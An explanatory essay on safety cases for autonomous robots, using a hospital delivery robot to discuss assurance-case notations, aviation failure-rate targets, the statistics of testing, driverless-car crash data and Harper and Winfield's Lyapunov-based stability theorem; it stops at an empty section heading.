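# Safety arguments for autonomous robots: how deductive design principles support assurance cases

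## What is a safety argument, and why is one hard to make for a robot?

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear plants, railways, aircraft, medical devices and robots that move among people. The safety argument is the reasoning in the case that leads from evidence and premises to the claim of safety. This reasoning is hard to get right for a robot because its behaviour depends on surroundings that its designers neither control nor fully know. Chris Harper and Alan Winfield, roboticists at the University of the West of England, gave an early and clear statement of one response, which is to deduce the robot's behaviour from stated principles so that much of the argument for its safety already exists when the design is finished.

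The running example is a delivery robot in a hospital corridor. It carries medicines and linen between wards, is heavy enough to hurt someone, and must stop before it reaches a person.

### What goes into a safety case, and who reads it

The claim for the corridor robot might be that it injures nobody while making deliveries in one hospital's ward block. The evidence would be test reports, calculations and service records. The argument is the reasoning that shows why this evidence is enough to support the claim. Premises are the argument's assumptions, such as the robot's braking force. The operating domain is the range of places, conditions and users that the claim covers.

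The premises of a safety argument can limit a robot's operating domain. Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, describe an infrared camera that detects workers near a machine. The camera works only if body heat reaches it through the workers' clothing. No other component can make that premise true, so the manufacturer may have to restrict what people wear near the machine, which narrows the operating domain.

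Several parties write safety cases, each making a different claim. In Adler and Klaes's scheme, the supplier of a safety component claims that the component has some property, the manufacturer claims that the whole system is acceptably safe for its intended use, and the operating company claims the same for its actual use of the system. For the corridor robot, these would be the sensor maker, the robot maker and the hospital. Certification bodies, auditors, regulators and customers then judge the case. According to *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021) by the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group, a British group of safety engineers and academics, the case should inform decisions to deploy a system, change it, collect more evidence about it and retire it. The group warns against treating the case as a document to hand over once to satisfy an obligation.

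Many industries follow standards instead of making an explicit safety argument. These standards mostly list the evidence to produce. DO-178C, the guidelines for software on commercial aircraft, sets 71 objectives for the most critical programs but gives no explicit rationale for them, as Rushby observed in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (2015). This approach works well while new systems resemble old ones. But Adler and Klaes point out that the reasoning behind a standard rests on premises, such as that safety functions are simple, and that an auditor who checks every required document may never notice that one of those premises is no longer true for a new system.

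### The same argument in two notations

Two graphical notations dominate. Researchers at the University of York developed Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) in the early 1990s, and the firm Adelard developed Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE). In GSN, goals are claims, a strategy describes how lower goals support a higher one, and solutions are references to evidence. Written as text instead of boxes, a small argument about the corridor robot looks like this in GSN, with *d* standing for some fixed distance:

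- Goal 1: The robot stops before it reaches a person.
  - Context: Corridors of the ward block, with dry floors.
  - Assumption: Nobody moves towards the robot while it brakes.
  - Strategy: Argument over detection and braking.
    - Goal 2: The robot detects every person while the gap is still at least *d*. Solution: Detection trial report.
    - Goal 3: Once it detects a person, the robot comes to rest in less than *d*. Solution: Brake test report.

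And in CAE:

- Claim: In the dry corridors of the ward block, the robot stops before it reaches a person.
- Argument: The robot detects the person with at least *d* to spare and then travels less than *d*. We assume that the person does not close the gap meanwhile. Some gap therefore remains when the robot is at rest.
  - Subclaim: The robot detects every person while the gap is still at least *d*. Evidence: Detection trial report.
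  - Subclaim: Once it detects a person, the robot comes to rest in less than *d*. Evidence: Brake test report.

GSN and CAE differ only modestly. Rushby notes that their boxes have different shapes and that arrows run from claim to support in GSN but from support to claim in CAE. A more substantial difference is that CAE users focus on the written justification of each step, while GSN users rely more on the overall layout. Rushby also complains that both notations leave part of their meaning undefined, including how a reader should treat assumptions.

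Neither notation makes an argument more likely to be true. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) states that GSN only documents what an author asserts. But the layout does give assessors specific points to challenge. An assessor reading the example would probably challenge the assumption first, since nurses in a hurry often walk towards robots.

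### Deductive and inductive steps

In a deductive step, the conclusion must be true if the premises are true. The step up to Goal 1 is deductive, so no experiment is needed to check the inference. If the robot detects the person at a distance of at least *d* and travels less than *d* before it stops, and the person does not approach, then the two cannot touch.

An inductive step makes its conclusion more likely without guaranteeing it. The step from the detection trial report to Goal 2 is inductive. Suppose engineers walked in front of the robot 500 times, in different clothes and lighting, and it detected them every time. This is decent evidence that it detects *every* person, but the next person might be a patient lying on the floor under a blanket, which the engineers didn't test.

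Deduction therefore leaves doubt only in the premises, where people can look for it. One easily missed premise is completeness, meaning that the argument covers every case. Rushby gives the example of an argument that an aircraft component is safe in the air, on the ground and in transition between them. This supports "safe" only if the aircraft has no other mode. Rushby holds that a safety case as a whole can never amount to proof, because some uncertainty about the world always remains. Whether the steps above the evidence should all be deductive is still disputed.

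### Principle and corollary, safety and liveness

A design principle is a general statement about how systems of a given kind must be built. A corollary is a more specific rule that follows from the principle and facts about the robot and its setting. For example, one principle might be that a robot must always be able to stop before it reaches a person. The robot can brake only for people its sensors have detected, and it needs more room to stop when it moves faster. The corollary is that the distance the robot can see limits how fast it may travel. The limit is high in a long, empty corridor and very low at a blind corner, where somebody may be standing out of view.

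The corollary is useful because a programmer can build it into the controller and an inspector can check that it is there. The same principle gives a lower limit for a robot with weaker brakes, so its designers don't have to discover that limit through collisions with people.

The principle itself is not derived in this way. Harper makes this point about formal methods, the mathematical techniques for showing that a program matches its specification, in the October 2000 position paper *Challenges for Designing Intelligent Systems for Safety Critical Applications*. Every formal system starts from axioms that its users accept without proof, and in system design some of those axioms state what the system should do. An engineer can prove that a program meets its specification and still have specified the wrong behaviour.

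The principle about stopping concerns safety in a narrow, technical sense. A safety property holds if the system never enters a state identified as hazardous. Liveness is the property that the system eventually achieves its goal, in this case delivering the linen. Proving one does not prove the other. A robot that never leaves its charging point satisfies the stopping principle but never delivers the linen, and a robot that always delivers it may hit people on the way. The two properties also differ in how they can be refuted. A single moment in a hazardous state refutes a safety property, but no finite wait refutes liveness with no deadline, because the robot might still arrive.

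In practice, designers trade safety against performance. Adler and Klaes note that permanently limiting a robot arm's speed and force reduces the risk but slows its work, and that an emergency stop is often a cruder response than steering around the person. They add that shutting down can itself be dangerous. A motionless robot is safe only with respect to the listed hazard, and it could create another by blocking a fire exit.

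### Where the one-in-a-billion target comes from

One real high-level safety argument comes from civil aviation. It concludes with the requirement that any single failure condition capable of bringing down a large aircraft should occur no more than once in a billion flying hours. Harper reconstructs the argument from *System Design and Analysis*, certification guidance from Europe's Joint Aviation Authorities (JAA), as follows.

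1. Large aircraft suffer about one fatal accident per million flying hours.
2. Failures of the aircraft's systems cause about a tenth of these accidents.
3. A new type of aircraft should be no worse in this respect than the types already in service.
4. Therefore system failures may cause at most one fatal accident per ten million hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour.
5. A new type has about a hundred possible failure conditions that could cause such an accident.
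6. Therefore each condition may have a probability of at most (10⁻⁶ × 10%) / 100 = 10⁻⁹ per hour.

The two lines that begin with "therefore" are deductive. The chance that at least one of a hundred failure conditions occurs is at most the sum of their separate chances, 100 × 10⁻⁹ = 10⁻⁷, whether or not the failures are independent. The accident rate and the tenth are inductive, since they use a past record to predict the future. The claim that a new aircraft should be no worse than the old ones is a value judgement, which JAA introduces with the words "it seems reasonable".

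The figure of a hundred conditions has the weakest support. JAA assumed it "arbitrarily". It needed some such figure because otherwise nobody could tell whether a design met the overall target until they had analysed all its systems together. If an aircraft had a thousand such conditions, the same limit on each would allow system failures alone to cause 10⁻⁶ accidents per hour, as much as the entire historical accident rate.

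The figure is older than the European guidance. FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the current guidance from the American regulator, traces it to British work on Concorde in the 1960s. The British authority first set only a total of 10⁻⁷, found that adding up every hazard was onerous, and then divided the total by an assumed hundred hazards to get 10⁻⁹. FAA has kept this number, but cautions that meeting it does not by itself show compliance if experience indicates that the failure can happen, and that the values are not accident-rate goals. It retains the values because aircraft designed this way, with fail-safe techniques and engineering judgement alongside the arithmetic, have proved acceptably safe in service. That is a reasonable basis for keeping a figure far too small for any flight-test programme to confirm, but the service record comes from aircraft with pilots.

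### The pilot in the premises

Harper objects to the split between the 10% of accidents caused by systems and the 90% caused by human error, weather and similar factors. The 90% includes all errors in the interaction between the aircraft and its environment. This split makes sense only if a pilot handles everything outside the aircraft and the systems merely carry the pilot's commands to the control surfaces. That was a fair description when the argument came into use, because the systems were largely mechanical linkages and hydraulics. But computers that generate their own commands can cause failures that once only a pilot or an air traffic controller could have caused, so an unknown part of the 90% moves into the systems' share.

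JAA's definitions support Harper's point. A *failure* is a loss of function or a malfunction, an *error* is an incorrect action by flight crew or maintenance staff, and an *event*, such as a gust, originates outside the aeroplane. A flight computer that works exactly as specified but issues a disastrous command does not fit clearly into any of these categories. JAA partly recognises the problem by telling applicants to examine how a system's normal response to abnormal external conditions might create a hazard, but the count of a hundred has no obvious place for it. JAA also excludes software, which makes most of an autonomous robot's decisions, from these methods on the ground that nobody can feasibly assess how many errors remain in a program.

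Removing the pilot raises a further difficulty, which Harper illustrates with the Lufthansa Airbus A320 that overran the runway at Warsaw on 14 September 1993. In Harper's account, air traffic control had misinformed the pilots about the wind, and the aircraft landed too fast and banked. Because its wings were still generating lift, its weight did not settle evenly on the wheels, so the control logic held back the wheel brakes and the spoilers, the panels that help slow an aircraft on the ground. Harper argues that the logic was right, because braking on unevenly loaded wheels can throw an aircraft off the side of the runway. An outside disturbance had exceeded what the system could tolerate and led to a hazard, even though the system made no faulty decision.

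The account rests on web material and Harper's memory of press reports, and its verdict is debatable. A designer who had foreseen such a landing might have written a different rule, and there is no sharp line between an extreme environment and a bound set too low. Even so, if the surroundings alone would push a robot into a hazardous state once in 100,000 hours, a target of one internal fault in a billion hours adds almost no safety. Harper suggests that it may not be worth reducing internal failures below about a tenth of the environmental risk, here one in a million hours.

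Regulators have since tried to apply the airliner rule to unmanned aircraft. Clothier and Wu (2012), in *A Review of System Safety Failure Probability Objectives for Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, examined an August 2011 draft from an international group of aviation authorities. The draft treated the loss of any function needed for continued safe flight as catastrophic, wherever the aircraft was flying. That is sound for an airliner, which always has people on board, but the harm from an unmanned aircraft depends on who is underneath, how hard it hits and what shelter people have. Some classes cannot kill anyone. Clothier and Wu used a model of expected deaths on the ground and concluded that one rule for all places and sizes would not manage the risk effectively.

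Guidance from the European regulator EASA for remotely piloted aircraft does not cover another part of the missing pilot's job, detecting and avoiding other traffic. It instead calls for operating limits, such as flying only in airspace closed to other aircraft. This is a good safety argument, but it covers a much smaller operating domain.

A hospital cannot close its corridors to patients, so the corridor robot's maker has to argue about the interactions that the aviation target assigned to the pilot. Adler and Klaes describe why this is hard for mobile robots in general. To steer around a person, a robot has to predict where that person is going and allow for whatever its sensors cannot see, and each prediction relies on assumptions about the setting that the designers may never have written down. The setting is also open-ended. If the engineers do not know that porters sometimes pull beds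 backwards through the ward doors, no requirement will cover it, and a robot that meets all of its requirements may still drive into a porter.

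## Why derive a robot's behaviour instead of training and testing it?

If nobody can list everything that porters do with beds, engineers could let the robot learn by running it among porters, or in a simulation of them, and keeping whichever controller has the fewest collisions. Methods of this kind dominated research on such robots around 2000, but Harper, then a part-time doctoral student, thought that safety-critical systems would need designs deduced from general principles and could not rely purely on machine learning or evolutionary computing.

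### Harper's two objections

Harper gave two reasons in the 2004 thesis *A Rational Methodology for Designing Behaviour Based Systems for Safety Related Applications*. First, a developer who arrives at a controller by trial and error can offer only more trials as evidence that it is safe, and most critical applications require such a high level of safety that the testing would be impractical. Second, a developer who relies on inductive steps can say less about the properties of the finished system, which weakens its certification. Harper concluded that a rational theory of design was the only way to certify such a system objectively.

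Harper and Winfield repeated the logical objection in their 2006 paper, *A Methodology for Provably Stable Behaviour-based Intelligent Control*. Their examples were genetic algorithms, which breed and select candidate designs, and learning classifier systems, which revise if-then rules based on reward.

Suppose a genetic algorithm has produced a controller for the corridor robot, and in ten thousand simulated shifts the robot slows down near every doorway. It may be reacting to the doorways or to a darker strip of floor that the simulator draws in front of them. The test results are consistent with both explanations, but a robot that reacts to the strip may not slow down on a ward with pale thresholds. If the designer had instead derived the speed limit from how far the robot can see, they could state what it would do there and why.

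Harper and Winfield added that intelligent control does not strictly need learning. They cited a robot that Jonathan Connell had built at MIT without it. By Harper's account, the robot wandered around a working office, avoided the people who walked in and out, and collected empty soda cans. One robot is weak evidence about intelligent control in general. Despite Connell's robot, researchers moved on to machine learning, for reasons Harper did not completely agree with.

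### How long would the test take?

The objection about testing rests on how many hours a robot must run without a dangerous failure to rule out a given failure rate. If a robot fails dangerously at a constant average rate of *p* per hour, its chance of running for *T* hours without such a failure is e^(−*pT*). For a failure-free run to rule out the rate *p* with 95% confidence, a robot with that rate must have at most a 5% chance of completing the run by luck. Setting e^(−*pT*) = 0.05 gives *T* = 2.996/*p*, or about 3/*p* hours.

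| Dangerous failure rate to rule out | Failure-free hours | One robot, day and night | 1,000 robots, day and night |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 hours | 30,000 | 3.4 years | 30 hours |
| 1 in a million hours | 3 million | 342 years | 4 months |
| 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million | 3,420 years | 3.4 years |
| 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 342 years |

The table assumes that the test produces no failures. A single failure raises the required amount of testing from 3/*p* to about 4.7/*p*, and if engineers then repair the program, they have to test the result as a new program.

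The bottom row is the airliner target. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that even this target leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. They thought the requirement was reasonable because an aircraft has many critical systems, but they didn't think anyone could demonstrate that a system met it.

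Butler and Finelli made a similar calculation at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, published the same year. They started from a stricter requirement, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a whole ten-hour flight, and worked out how long testers would wait on average to see one failure. The wait is ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, for a single system and 114 years for 10,000 copies running at once. Butler and Finelli note that fault-tolerant systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies.

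They also considered getting around the problem by extrapolating from debugging, using a reliability growth model. In an earlier experiment, a program's failure rate had fallen from 98% of inputs to under 0.1% over six successive versions. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement, and the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years of running time to appear.

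Another option is to test faster than real time, which Butler and Finelli found can work for some systems. A system that receives one input a day needs only about 1.3 years of testing if a test rig can run each input in a tenth of a second. But a flight control system takes in at least ten inputs a second, and a moving robot is similar. A fast simulator would help with the corridor robot only to the extent that simulated nurses behave like real ones.

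Littlewood and Strigini asked what an observer should believe after a test with no failures. If the observer starts with no opinion and sees *t*₀ hours without failure, the probability of at least *t* more hours without failure is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*), which is one half when *t* equals *t*₀. A robot that has run safely for 1,000 hours therefore has an even chance of running safely for another 1,000, far short of a billion. The observer can be more confident than this only if they had other grounds for confidence before the test.

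Harper's design theory is meant to supply such grounds. Littlewood and Strigini were sceptical of those too. If a design method has succeeded in *n* projects out of *n*, and the observer had no earlier opinion of it, the expected probability of success next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), so ten successes out of ten give 11/12. A deductive method therefore has to rely on the content of the deduction, because its track record would leave it as short of evidence as a learned controller.

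One problem with testing is that software does not degrade smoothly. A mechanical engineer can overload a bracket and, if it holds, trust it under normal loads, but a program that handles a hard case may still fail on an easy one. Harper quotes a story from Nancy Leveson, a specialist in software safety, who rode in a car at a demonstration of an automated highway. On a straight road the car suddenly turned left, and the safety driver had to grab the wheel. A shadow about four inches wide had confused the vision system.

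*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, the general industrial standard for safety-related electronics, still highly recommends statistical testing for validating software at the strictest safety level, though it acknowledges that ultra-high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

However, the strength of Harper's objection depends on which row of the table applies. Harper doubted that any method could justify a claimed failure rate of one in a billion for autonomous behaviour, but many robots would replace people who fail far more often than that. Littlewood and Strigini gave the example of robotic surgery. Surgeons make a fair number of mistakes, so a moderately dependable robot would often reduce the risk.

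### What driverless fleets have shown

Driverless cars are the best available test of this, because human drivers set a target that a large fleet can approach. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock at the research institute RAND, starts from the American rate of 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles, or about 270 per billion hours at 25 miles per hour. By the 3/*p* rule, a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without killing anyone to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no worse. That would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Estimating the fleet's death rate to within 20% would take the same hundred cars 400 years and 8.8 billion miles, because that precision requires about 96 deaths.

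Injuries are much more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so a few million injury-free miles would be enough for those. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list of safety engineers, Ladkin (2025) was disappointed that the RAND report cites neither of the 1993 papers. In the same exchange, Phil Koopman, who works on autonomous vehicle safety, called the report dated because later work had explored many limits to inferring acceptable safety from such a calculation.

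The fleets have since driven much further. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, reports driverless mileage in five American areas totalling 271 million miles by the end of June 2026. It also reports 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. The difference is 55 crashes, which implies about three crashes instead of 58, regardless of who was at fault. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026) gives a difference of 841 for injury crashes of any severity. These gaps are too large to be luck, though a badly chosen human benchmark could account for some of them.

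An independent study supports the same conclusion. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), compared Waymo's cars with human drivers in four cities and found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile of the kind people typically report to the police. From 2021 to 2024, Waymo's cars had 1.28 such crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06, according to Smart Cities Dive. Carrier Management (2026), an insurance trade publication, reported that Waymo's rate is based on only 64 crashes in about 50 million miles. This makes the rate uncertain by about a quarter either way, but it is still well below the human rate.

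The data in *Rise of the machines* are patchier than its headline result suggests. The researchers had to judge from written descriptions which crashes a person would have reported, and they kept about 22% of the 736 in the data. Cruise, another robotaxi company, had 50 such crashes, but only Waymo's mileage was available, so Cruise's crash rate is unknown. The paper limits its results to the vehicles it covered and says this way of coding crashes is unsustainable as fleets grow.

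Together, these figures are good evidence that a driving system with large learned components can be safer than the average human driver where it operates. To that extent, Harper's argument was too broad. Statistical validation is practical when the target is the human crash rate and the fleet is big enough.

But driverless cars drove their first 50 million miles among other road users before anyone could do the IIHS comparison, whereas a safety case has to support the decision to start driving. Small samples are also weak evidence. Waymo reports no serious crashes in its first 5.4 million miles in Atlanta. Average human drivers would have had about 1.2 over that distance, but they would also have had none about 30% of the time.

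For deaths, the position has barely changed since 2016. At the national rate, human drivers would have killed about three people in 271 million miles, which is too few for a precise comparison. The airliner target of one in a billion per hour is also still far off. At 25 miles per hour, 271 million miles is about 11 million hours, so even a perfect record would show only that the rate is below about 280 in a billion. Meeting the target would take 75 billion miles with a perfect record. Waymo drives more than 4 million miles a week, and at 4 million that would take about 360 years.

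The results don't transfer easily to new settings either. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reported a 76% reduction in crashes in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, and a crash rate slightly higher than human drivers' in Austin, where the sample was small. The corridor robot's maker would have less evidence than the operators of any of these fleets. It might have twenty robots, and it is unlikely to find a record of how often porters with trolleys knock patients over.

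### Checking a controller after training

Harper's logical objection seems weaker than the one about testing. It conflates how someone found a controller with what anyone can later show about it. A mathematician may guess a formula from examples and then prove it, and the proof is still valid. Once training stops, a learned controller is a fixed function from sensor readings to motor commands. It either has a given safety property or lacks it, and in principle an engineer could find out which.

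In *A Direct Path to Dependable Software* (2009), Jackson made the related argument that software developers should produce direct evidence that their product is dependable, so that the claim does not rest on how well the development process works. By that standard, a proof about a learned controller is as good as a proof about a derived one.

Harper and Winfield's own laboratory had already produced such proofs. They present their 2006 paper as a continuation of work by Jin, who proved stability for a class of neural controllers that adapt while they run, and by Randall, who extended the proofs to mechanisms whose links form closed loops. Winfield co-authored both works. These earlier proofs are hard to reconcile with the thesis's claim that deductive design is the *only* way to objective certification.

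A better, practical defence of Harper's position is that engineers can seldom prove much about a system that wasn't designed with proof in mind. Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that formal verification of life-critical computers at NASA is tractable only if the design lends itself to it. In *Design Strategy for a Formally Verified Reliable Computing Platform*, Butler, Caldwell and Di Vito (1991) openly chose techniques that they could characterise completely in mathematics over more powerful or flexible ones that they could only simulate and test. On this view, the objection to a large neural network is that its size and tangled structure make it hard to verify, and this objection weakens whenever someone builds a tool that can handle a larger network.

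A robot that keeps learning in service is harder to assure, because its controller may no longer be the one that engineers checked. In the online debate that prompted Harper's 2000 paper, Ken Frith asked how anyone could give satisfactory assurance for a system that keeps changing itself. A proof like Jin's, which also covers the adaptation, is one answer. Otherwise the maker has to freeze the controller or check it again after every change.

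### Perception

Perception is a stronger reason to accept some learning. Nobody can specify in pixels what all people look like, so designers cannot deduce a person detector from principles.

Harper's history of robotics illustrates the difficulty. The robots of the 1960s and 1970s, which reasoned from symbolic models of the world, worked well enough in plain rooms with simple blocks. Outdoors, they often mistook an object and its shadow for a different object, especially in the early morning and late afternoon when shadows were long. Harper blamed the attempt to maintain a symbolic model of everything around the robot, and preferred designs that connect sensors to actions without such a model.

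The corridor robot could follow that advice by stopping for anything solid that a laser scanner detects in its path, so it would not need to recognise people. But it would also stop for curtains and parked trolleys, and a beam at knee height would pass over a patient lying on the floor. If the hospital wants the robot to squeeze past trolleys but keep well clear of patients, the robot has to tell them apart, which in practice means using a learned detector.

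Even a rigorously deduced braking rule protects only the people the robot detects, so the arithmetic of testing still applies to the detector. By the same 3/*p* rule, the 500 clean detections in the corridor robot's trial support a miss rate of at most 3/500, or 0.6%, with 95% confidence. A robot that meets 200 people a day could still miss at least one on most days.

### Remove it, isolate it or withdraw

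Harper didn't offer deductive design as a solution for projects already under way in 2000. It was for systems ten or more years from service, and Harper assumed that prototypes would stay well away from the public, with trials of self-driving cars on public roads as an example of what to think hard about. Engineers who had to put AI into a safety-critical product at once got blunter advice, which Harper collected from Frith, Ladkin and others in the debate:

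- Redesign the system to remove the AI component, and do something else instead.
- If the customer won't allow that, isolate the AI component or interlock it with conventional ones, following an ordinary hazard analysis.
- If that is impossible, withdraw from the project.

For the last case, Ladkin based his justification on the British Computer Society's code of practice. He interpreted it to mean that engineers do not have to accept a contract that requires the impossible, and that they have a duty to tell the customer it is impossible.

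The advice to withdraw now looks over-cautious for road vehicles, though it was reasonable when a thin shadow could cause a car to veer off its line. The advice to isolate has held up better. In the corridor robot, a learned planner could choose the route and speed while a separate scanner and relay cut power to the motors and applied the brakes whenever something solid came too close. The planner could then be wrong quite often without hurting anyone, and the strict safety claim would depend on the scanner, the relay, the brakes and the rule for what counts as too close. Those parts are small enough to analyse, and the designers can derive the rule from speed and braking force without any training data.

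## How is one behaviour derived from a stability theorem?

Deriving a whole behaviour, such as returning to a charging point from anywhere in the corridor, is harder than calculating a stopping distance from speed and braking force. The designer has to choose an action for every situation the robot might be in and show that together these actions get it to the charging point. Harper and Winfield derived such behaviours from the mathematics of stability. Drawing on the study of animals, which mostly act to reach or avoid particular conditions, they treated each behaviour as motion through a space of possible states towards a goal state. A behaviour module is the part of the controller that produces one such behaviour by connecting sensor readings directly to actions.

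### Lyapunov's theorem

The theorem comes from the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov. Let *x* be the state of the system, with the goal at *x* = 0. A Lyapunov function *V* gives every state a number, zero at the goal and positive elsewhere, rather like height above the bottom of a bowl. If *V* never rises as the system moves, a system that starts near the goal stays near it. If *V* falls at every state except the goal, the system also settles there. In symbols, with *V*′ for the rate at which *V* changes over time:

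- *V*(0) = 0, and *V*(*x*) > 0 for every other *x* in some region around the goal.
- If *V*′ ≤ 0 throughout the region, the goal is stable.
- If *V*′ < 0 throughout the region except at the goal, the goal is asymptotically stable, which means that the system converges on it.

The method appeals to designers because they don't have to solve the equations of motion. *Underactuated Robotics* (Tedrake, 2024), a set of MIT lecture notes, introduces it with a swinging pendulum. There is no practical formula for the pendulum's angle over time, but friction drains its energy whenever it moves, so it must eventually come to rest.

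Suppose the corridor robot is on its way to a charger at *x* = 0 and its motors set its velocity exactly. A simple rule is to drive towards the charger at a speed in metres per second equal to half the remaining distance in metres, so *x*′ = −*x*/2. With *V* = *x*²/2, this gives *V*′ = *x* × *x*′ = −*x*²/2, which is negative everywhere except at the charger. The robot therefore converges on the charger from any distance. *V*′ also equals −*V*, so *V* decays exponentially, and a robot that starts 1 m away is within 1 cm after 9.2 seconds.

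Often the conclusion holds only in a limited region. Tedrake's example is *x*′ = −*x* + *x*³, for which the same *V* gives *V*′ = −*x*² + *x*⁴. This is negative only while *x* is between −1 and 1. If *x* starts at 0.9, it returns to zero, but if it starts at 1.1, it grows without bound. Failing to find a suitable *V* doesn't show that a system is unstable, because the theorem's condition is sufficient but not necessary.

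### Motors that push

Real motors apply force, which sets the robot's acceleration, so its velocity takes time to change. If the robot has position *x* and velocity *v*, the same *V* gives *V*′ = *xv*. When the robot is 1 m from the charger and rolling away at 1 m/s, *V*′ is +1 however hard it brakes, so no controller can meet Lyapunov's condition with this *V*.

The brakes do affect how quickly *V*′ changes. Differentiating once more gives *V*″ = *v*² + *xa*, where *a* is the acceleration. In *Direct Lyapunov design*, Harper and Winfield (2002) introduced a stability theorem about this second derivative and tried it on a simulated inverted pendulum. Their 2006 paper gives the proofs.

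In the second-order theorem, *V* may rise for a time. Let *m* be the largest rate at which it may be rising at the start, and suppose that for as long as *V* rises, *V*″ stays at or below some fixed negative number −*b*. Then *V* never exceeds

*V*₀ + *m*² / (2*b*),

where *V*₀ is its starting value. The proof follows the worst case. *V*′ starts at *m* and loses at least *b* every second, so it reaches zero after at most *m*/*b* seconds. Over that time *V* gains at most *m*(*m*/*b*) − ½*b*(*m*/*b*)², which is *m*²/(2*b*). A stone thrown upwards obeys the same formula, with *b* as gravity.

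Harper and Winfield's bound on *V*″ is negative, but their formula works only with its magnitude. With the minus sign left in, the calculated maximum would be lower than the starting value.

The theorem has two versions. For marginal stability, where the system stays near the goal but does not necessarily reach it, the bound on *V*″ must hold only while *V* is rising. For asymptotic stability, the bound must also hold when *V*′ is zero, so that *V* cannot stay constant. Once *V* starts falling, the proof uses Lyapunov's original theorem.

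The following numbers are not Harper and Winfield's. Treat the robot as a point mass at *x* = 1 m, moving away from the charger at 1 m/s, with a maximum braking of 2 m/s². Then:

- *V*₀ = 1²/2 = 0.5
- *V*′ = 1 × 1 = 1
- *V*″ = 1² + 1 × (−2) = −1

*V*″ starts at −1 and becomes more negative as the robot slows and moves further out. *V* therefore stays at or below 0.5 + 1²/(2 × 1) = 1.0, and *x* stays below 1.42 m (√2, about 1.41). The robot actually stops after 0.25 m, at *x* = 1.25 m. The bound is loose because it uses *V*″ = −1 throughout, while the true value falls to −2.5 by the time the robot stops.

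### Trouble close to the goal

If the same robot is at *x* = 0.1 m, again moving away at 1 m/s, full braking gives *V*″ = 1 − 0.2 = +0.8. The condition fails, even though the robot would stop safely at 0.35 m. At this speed, the condition fails anywhere within half a metre of the charger.

Slowing down helps only to a limited extent, because even at very low speed the most negative *V*″ that the brakes can produce is −2*x*, which approaches zero as *x* does. Therefore, no fixed bound −*b* can hold all the way to *x* = 0.

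The difficulty is general. Meigoli and Nikravesh (2012), in *Stability analysis of nonlinear systems using higher order derivatives of Lyapunov function*, describe earlier work by Kudaev and Yorke on a very similar condition, which requires either *V*′ or *V*″ to be negative at every state near the goal. Butz (1969), in *Higher order derivatives of Liapunov functions*, had shown this approach to be "vacuous", because the condition can hold only if *V*′ is already negative throughout some region around the goal, where Lyapunov's own theorem would suffice.

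The reason is easy to see with Harper and Winfield's fixed bound. Nothing moves at the goal, so *V*′ and *V*″ are both zero there. In a smooth system *V*″ is still close to zero nearby, so it cannot be below −*b*. The theorem can therefore be satisfied near the goal only if *V*′ < 0. But a robot driven by forces can be moving away from its goal however close it is, and then *V*′ is positive. Harper and Winfield don't cite Butz, whose paper was more than thirty years old when they published theirs.

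So for the point mass, the second-order theorem gives a sound limit on how far the robot strays when it starts well away from the charger, but it does not prove that the robot reaches the charger.

The usual way to prove arrival is to include velocity in *V*, as Tedrake does by using the pendulum's total energy. For the point mass, suppose the motors apply *a* = −*x* − *v*, like a spring and a damper, and define *E* = *x*²/2 + *v*²/2. Then *E*′ = *xv* + *v*(−*x* − *v*) = −*v*², which is never positive. *E*′ is zero whenever the robot is at rest, but away from the charger the spring term immediately sets it moving again. LaSalle's theorem, a standard extension of Lyapunov's, turns this argument into a rigorous proof that the robot converges on the charger.

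From the same start, *E* is 1, so *x*²/2 can never exceed 1. The second-order theorem gave the same limit. The required acceleration never exceeds the available 2 m/s², and the robot turns back at 1.28 m. Lyapunov's original theory and LaSalle's theorem are enough for this machine, at least, although Harper and Winfield justified their theorem by saying that applying Lyapunov's method to such machines requires extending the original theory.

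Butz found that adding the third derivative gives a condition that does work: the system converges if some weighted sum of *V*′, *V*″ and *V*‴, with a positive weight on *V*′ and no negative weights, is negative everywhere except at the goal. Meigoli and Nikravesh extended this to derivatives of any order. But Ahmadi and Parrilo proved in *On Higher Order Derivatives of Lyapunov Functions* that any such sum that establishes convergence also yields an ordinary Lyapunov function *W*, which is the same sum with each derivative lowered by one order. *W* falls along every path, and every path ends at the goal, where *W* is zero. If *W* were zero or negative anywhere else, it would fall further from there and never return to zero. *W* is therefore positive everywhere except at the goal, as a Lyapunov function must be.

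Higher derivatives can make a proof easier to find. In Ahmadi and Parrilo's example, a direct search for an equally complex ordinary Lyapunov function would have had 68 more unknowns. In *Higher Order Derivatives of Lyapunov Functions for Stability of Systems with Inputs*, Liu and Liberzon give a system that varies slowly over time and has no ordinary Lyapunov function that does not itself change over time. They prove the system stable starting from the squared distance to the goal. *Building a Better B-Dot* (2024) uses a step-by-step version of the method, in which *V* may rise for a while as long as it falls on average, to derive a controller that stops a satellite tumbling.

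### Six steps to a table of actions

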